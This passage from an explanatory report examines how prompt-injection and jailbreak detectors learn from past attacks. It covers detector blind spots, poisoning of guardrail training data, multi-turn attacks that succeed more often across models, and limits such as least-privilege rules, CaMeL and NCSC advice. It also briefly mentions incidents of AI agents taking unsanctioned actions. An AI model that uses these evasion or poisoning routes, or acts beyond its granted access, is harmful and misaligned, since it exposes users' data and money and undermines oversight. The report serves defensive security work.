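Let k = 5, q = 0.1 and λ = 50. These values and the release times in the table are all invented.

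| Time to release | Attacks before the fifth example | Attacks during release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 24 hours | 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| 7 days | 50 | 8,400 | 8,450 |

For a common attack like this one, nearly all the benefit comes from a faster release. This supports Cisco's practice of releasing a signature before a retrained model.

A fast release matters much less for a rare attack. If the same attack succeeded only once a day, the staff would still need about 50 successful attacks to collect five examples, which would take 50 days. Cutting the release time from 24 hours to two would save about one victim. The vendor would gain far more by noticing more of the attacks. With q = 0.5, the first term of the formula falls from 50 to 10, or to 2 if one example is also enough.

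However fast the loop is, it can't help the victim of an attack that is used only once. The update may protect other people from variants later, but the victim has already lost the data or money. A carefully planned theft from a single company might be this kind of attack.

q applies only to attacks that have already got past the detector, so it is different from the detector's detection rate. Staff might notice such an attack because its score was just below the threshold for blocking, because another company's guardrail flagged it, or because a customer complained. Suppose half of the attacks score close to the threshold, reviewers see a quarter of those, and they recognise four-fifths of the ones they see. Then q = 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. If the attack scores far below the threshold and nobody complains, q is close to zero and there is no real limit on the number of victims.

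The formula also assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate. Players in Tensor Trust mostly copied successful attacks within a day, so the rate could rise quickly if criminals behave the same way. If it starts at 50 an hour and doubles every six hours, about 6,500 attacks would succeed during a 24-hour release, compared with about 110 during a two-hour release. The formula also underestimates successful attacks because it assumes that the update reaches every customer at once and stops all later versions of the attack.

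Cisco learns of many attacks from published research, so it can sometimes release an update before anyone uses an attack, in which case there are no victims. But criminals who invent their own attacks have every reason to keep them secret.

### Attacks that never reach the training data

When a detector retrains on its own labels, any attack it misses enters the training data labelled as harmless. Suppose attackers use techniques A and B 1,000 times each, and the detector catches 900 of the A attacks but only 100 of the B attacks. The next training set will contain 100 examples of B labelled as attacks and 900 labelled as harmless. Retraining could make the detector even worse at catching B.

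The vendor's records would also be misleading, because they would contain nine times as many attacks with A as with B, although attackers used both equally often. If the vendor planned its work from those records, it would spend most of its effort on the technique it already catches.

Piet and colleagues built a self-trained detector that missed most attacks from two unfamiliar methods, which were somewhat like technique B. They did not retrain it on its own labels for those attacks, so their results don't show whether retraining would have made it worse.

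A vendor could correct the bias by checking random prompts that the detector did not flag, but this would be very slow. If the detector missed 20 attacks among a million prompts each day, a reviewer who read 1,000 random unflagged prompts a day would find one attack about every 50 days.

Looking for the effects of an attack is more efficient. Piet and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the jailbreaks their self-trained detector missed had produced a harmful answer. Active monitoring, their system for testing what a suspected jailbreak does, could catch three-quarters of those, or about 43 per cent of all the missed jailbreaks.

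They also let active monitoring label every prompt that the detector had passed, with no human check. The detection rate rose from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent, but the false positive rate also rose, from 1 to 1.1 per cent. In the invented example of a million prompts and 100 attacks a day, that would mean about one more attack caught every ten days and 1,000 more false alarms every day. The published figures are rounded, so these estimates are uncertain, but active monitoring looks much more useful for finding examples to show analysts than for blocking prompts automatically.

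Active monitoring would miss most prompt injections. For applications that can take actions, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs may include the model's full input and output, and its use of tools and other software. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

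This kind of monitoring can catch an attack whose wording is completely new, but the developer has to know what normal behaviour looks like. Complete logs also contain private material that customers are reluctant to share with a vendor, so a developer might detect an attack that the vendor can't learn from.

### Wrong and planted labels

Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to new attacks. Cisco labels most prompts automatically, and Swanda and colleagues have people check a sample to see whether the automatic labels have begun to differ from human judgement. Such a difference can mean that attacks have changed or that the labelling system has got worse. The checks also help them tell whether a false alarm came from the detector or from unclear instructions to the labelling system.

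Poisoning happens when bad training data damages a model. Piet and colleagues use the word for a detector's own mistakes building up as it retrains, but it more often means that somebody planted the bad data on purpose. Data and model poisoning is one of the ten risks on OWASP's 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

A guardrail that learns from strangers' prompts seems an obvious target for poisoning, because attackers write part of its training data. An attacker might want the vendor to label an attack as harmless, so that later versions let it through. A vandal or competitor might want the vendor to label ordinary text as an attack, so that the guardrail blocks legitimate customers. The vendor would probably discover the blocking fairly soon because those customers would complain, but an attack labelled as harmless might stay hidden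 until someone used it.

This argument is based on attackers' incentives, not on a measured success rate. The self-training experiment did not include adaptive attackers, so it can't show whether the argument is correct.

A large pool of data gives less protection against planted prompts than one might expect. Fifty planted prompts among a million are negligible overall, but if the vendor has only 200 genuine examples of a rare technique, 50 planted ones would make up a fifth of the detector's examples of it. A small number of false examples would do the most harm with rare and new techniques, which is where vendors hope pooled data will help most.

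Cisco's ordinary precautions, such as combining labels from several sources, should help against poisoning. Cisco can also roll back a poisoned version, but the planted examples would remain in the training data and affect the next version unless someone found and removed them. Labels based on an outcome, such as a correct password in Gandalf, should be harder to fake than a user's report that a prompt was harmless.

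### Attacks spread over a conversation

Many collections of attack data treat each prompt separately, but an attacker can also work toward a goal over several messages. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study published in May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from five companies against both kinds of attack. They sent 30,090 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks within 1,456 longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to the model's replies. They counted an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's objective.

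The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Single-prompt attacks that succeeded | Attacks within conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

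Twelve of the 15 models were easier to attack in longer conversations, while Amazon's three Nova models were harder to attack. An attack's success depended far more on the model than on the attacker's approach. Average success rates ranged from 20 per cent for gradual escalation to 30 per cent for role-play, but within each approach the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

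The two columns come from separate sets of attacks, so the choice of attacks, rather than the conversation, may explain part of each difference. Conley and Chang also chose many of their prompts because they were hard to resist, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real traffic. But each conversation contained almost five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher than the figures in the table.

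The study tested models without guardrails and did not examine any vendor's records, so its relevance to crowd-sourced attack data is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If an attacker builds up a request over six messages, each may look harmless by itself. A detector that scores messages one at a time could miss all six, and an analyst who later saw only one might also label it harmless. BinaryShield compares individual prompts, and Piet and colleagues left out jailbreaks that need more than one message, so we learn little about this problem from either.

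Vendors can score whole conversations instead of single messages. Cisco's attack generator already produces multi-turn attacks that its detectors can learn from. But if a guardrail rechecks the entire conversation after each of ten equally long messages, it processes 55 messages' worth of text instead of ten. It also has to store more private text for longer. Ending a session after repeated flags, as tested on Gandalf, does not help if no single message triggers a flag.

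Cisco concluded that protection has to move outside the model, SC Media reports. It recommends guardrails, which it sells, along with monitoring, application policies and red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This study is good evidence that the models need outside protection, but it did not test any guardrails, so it does not show how well they provide that protection.

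### What imperfect detection can still do

A detector that misses some attacks can still be worth using, especially if the developer combines it with others that miss different attacks, as in Gandalf. If each of three detectors misses 20 per cent of attacks of a new kind, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 per cent of the attacks get past all three. If all three learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, 20 per cent still get through. Real combinations presumably fall in between, so a vendor gains more from adding a detector that works differently than from adding another trained on the same attacks.

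Each detector also adds false alarms. Three detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, could together flag up to 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts, or 3,000 a day in the earlier example.

Detection also makes attacks more expensive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices each failed attempt with probability r and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens is

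p / (p + (1 − p)r)

because an unnoticed failure simply leads to another attempt. With r = 2 per cent, the attacker eventually wins about 93 per cent of the time if p is 20 per cent, but only about 34 per cent of the time if p is 1 per cent. These inputs are also invented. A guardrail that lowers p therefore helps in two ways, since each attempt is less likely to work and the attacker has to risk more of them.

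This benefit is smaller when an attacker can practise elsewhere or easily open new accounts. It is also small for hidden text on a web page, which takes almost no money or effort to leave in place for years.

Human reviewers, like those at Cisco, can notice things that no detector has learned to look for. They work best when the software sends them a few unusual cases, so false alarms limit them too. They are also too slow to prevent most attacks, unless the application waits for a person's approval before acting.

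### Limiting what a successful attack can do

All of these replies concern noticing attacks, but David C thinks developers should concentrate on what happens when an attack succeeds. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy". In computer security, this is a program that someone with less authority can trick into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

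David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. If an assistant can read a customer database and send email, the developer should ask what a stranger could do with direct access to both. If the potential harm is unacceptable, the developer needs safeguards in ordinary software, which the model can't override. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice. He is also wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

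One rule he finds attractively simple came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to open the company's accounts, because the stranger can't open them. The rule works equally well against known and new attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

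In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a more elaborate design called CaMeL. Swanda and colleagues describe it as applying traditional software security principles to language models, including control flow integrity, which means ensuring that a program follows only its intended sequence of steps. CaMeL's central idea is to separate control, which comes from the user's request, from untrusted data.

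Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice that has just arrived. The application can work out the steps before the model reads the invoice:

1. Open the invoice.
2. Find the amount and the account number.
3. Make the payment.

The invoice could contain a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, but that instruction can't add a fourth step. A forged invoice could still supply a criminal's account number, and the assistant would follow the correct steps and pay the wrong person. The application also needs a rule about where information from an invoice may go, such as allowing payments only to approved suppliers.

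Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC now gives similar advice. It tells organisations to give agents the minimum access they need, for the shortest time, and never to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. The NCSC considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if nobody can understand, monitor or contain its actions.

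On 20 August 2026, the NCSC published further advice after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment that limits what it can reach). This advice is interim while the agency works on formal guidance.

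According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP likewise tells developers in its 2026 list to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. For agents, it recommends fewer tools, each with fewer functions and permissions.

Such limits protect the first victim, which a feedback loop can't do, and they reduce the losses from a slow response. Suppose a support agent can issue refunds, and ordinary software caps each one at £50. If every successful attack obtains one refund, the 1,250 attacks in the earlier calculation cost at most £62,500, and the 150 attacks at most £7,500. A company has good reason to want both the cap and faster updates, because the cap limits the damage from each attack and faster updates reduce the number of attacks.

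### What the limits cost

An assistant is useful largely because it can combine information from many places and act on it, which these designs restrict. According to The Record, the proponent of one design that David C mentions acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Under the rule about privileges, an assistant that answers customers' emails can't look up internal records while it reads a customer's message. It could still look up that customer's own order, which the customer is entitled to see, but the developer has to build a way to check who the customer is. Work that draws on many strangers' documents and ends in an important action, such as choosing a supplier and signing a contract, is much harder to fit within the rule.

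Fixed steps cause a similar difficulty. They suit the invoice because the user knows in advance what should happen, but not a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the right steps depend on what the emails contain. If the application lets the emails determine the steps, it loses much of the protection.

Human approval can restore some flexibility, but it takes time and attention. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each decision takes 15 seconds, its user spends 50 minutes a day on approvals. Many people would start approving without reading. Asking only about actions that are hard or impossible to undo makes more sense, but the developer again has to decide in advance which actions those are.

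Developers can also get the limits wrong, as the leaks through Copilot's trusted services showed. Some attacks need no special permissions. A jailbreak succeeds as soon as the model produces the forbidden text, and a hidden instruction can make an assistant with no tools write a misleading summary. Developers can't prevent these attacks by removing tools, because the harm is in the answer. They will still have to rely on the model's own training and on detectors, so gaps in what the detectors learn from past attacks can leave applications exposed.
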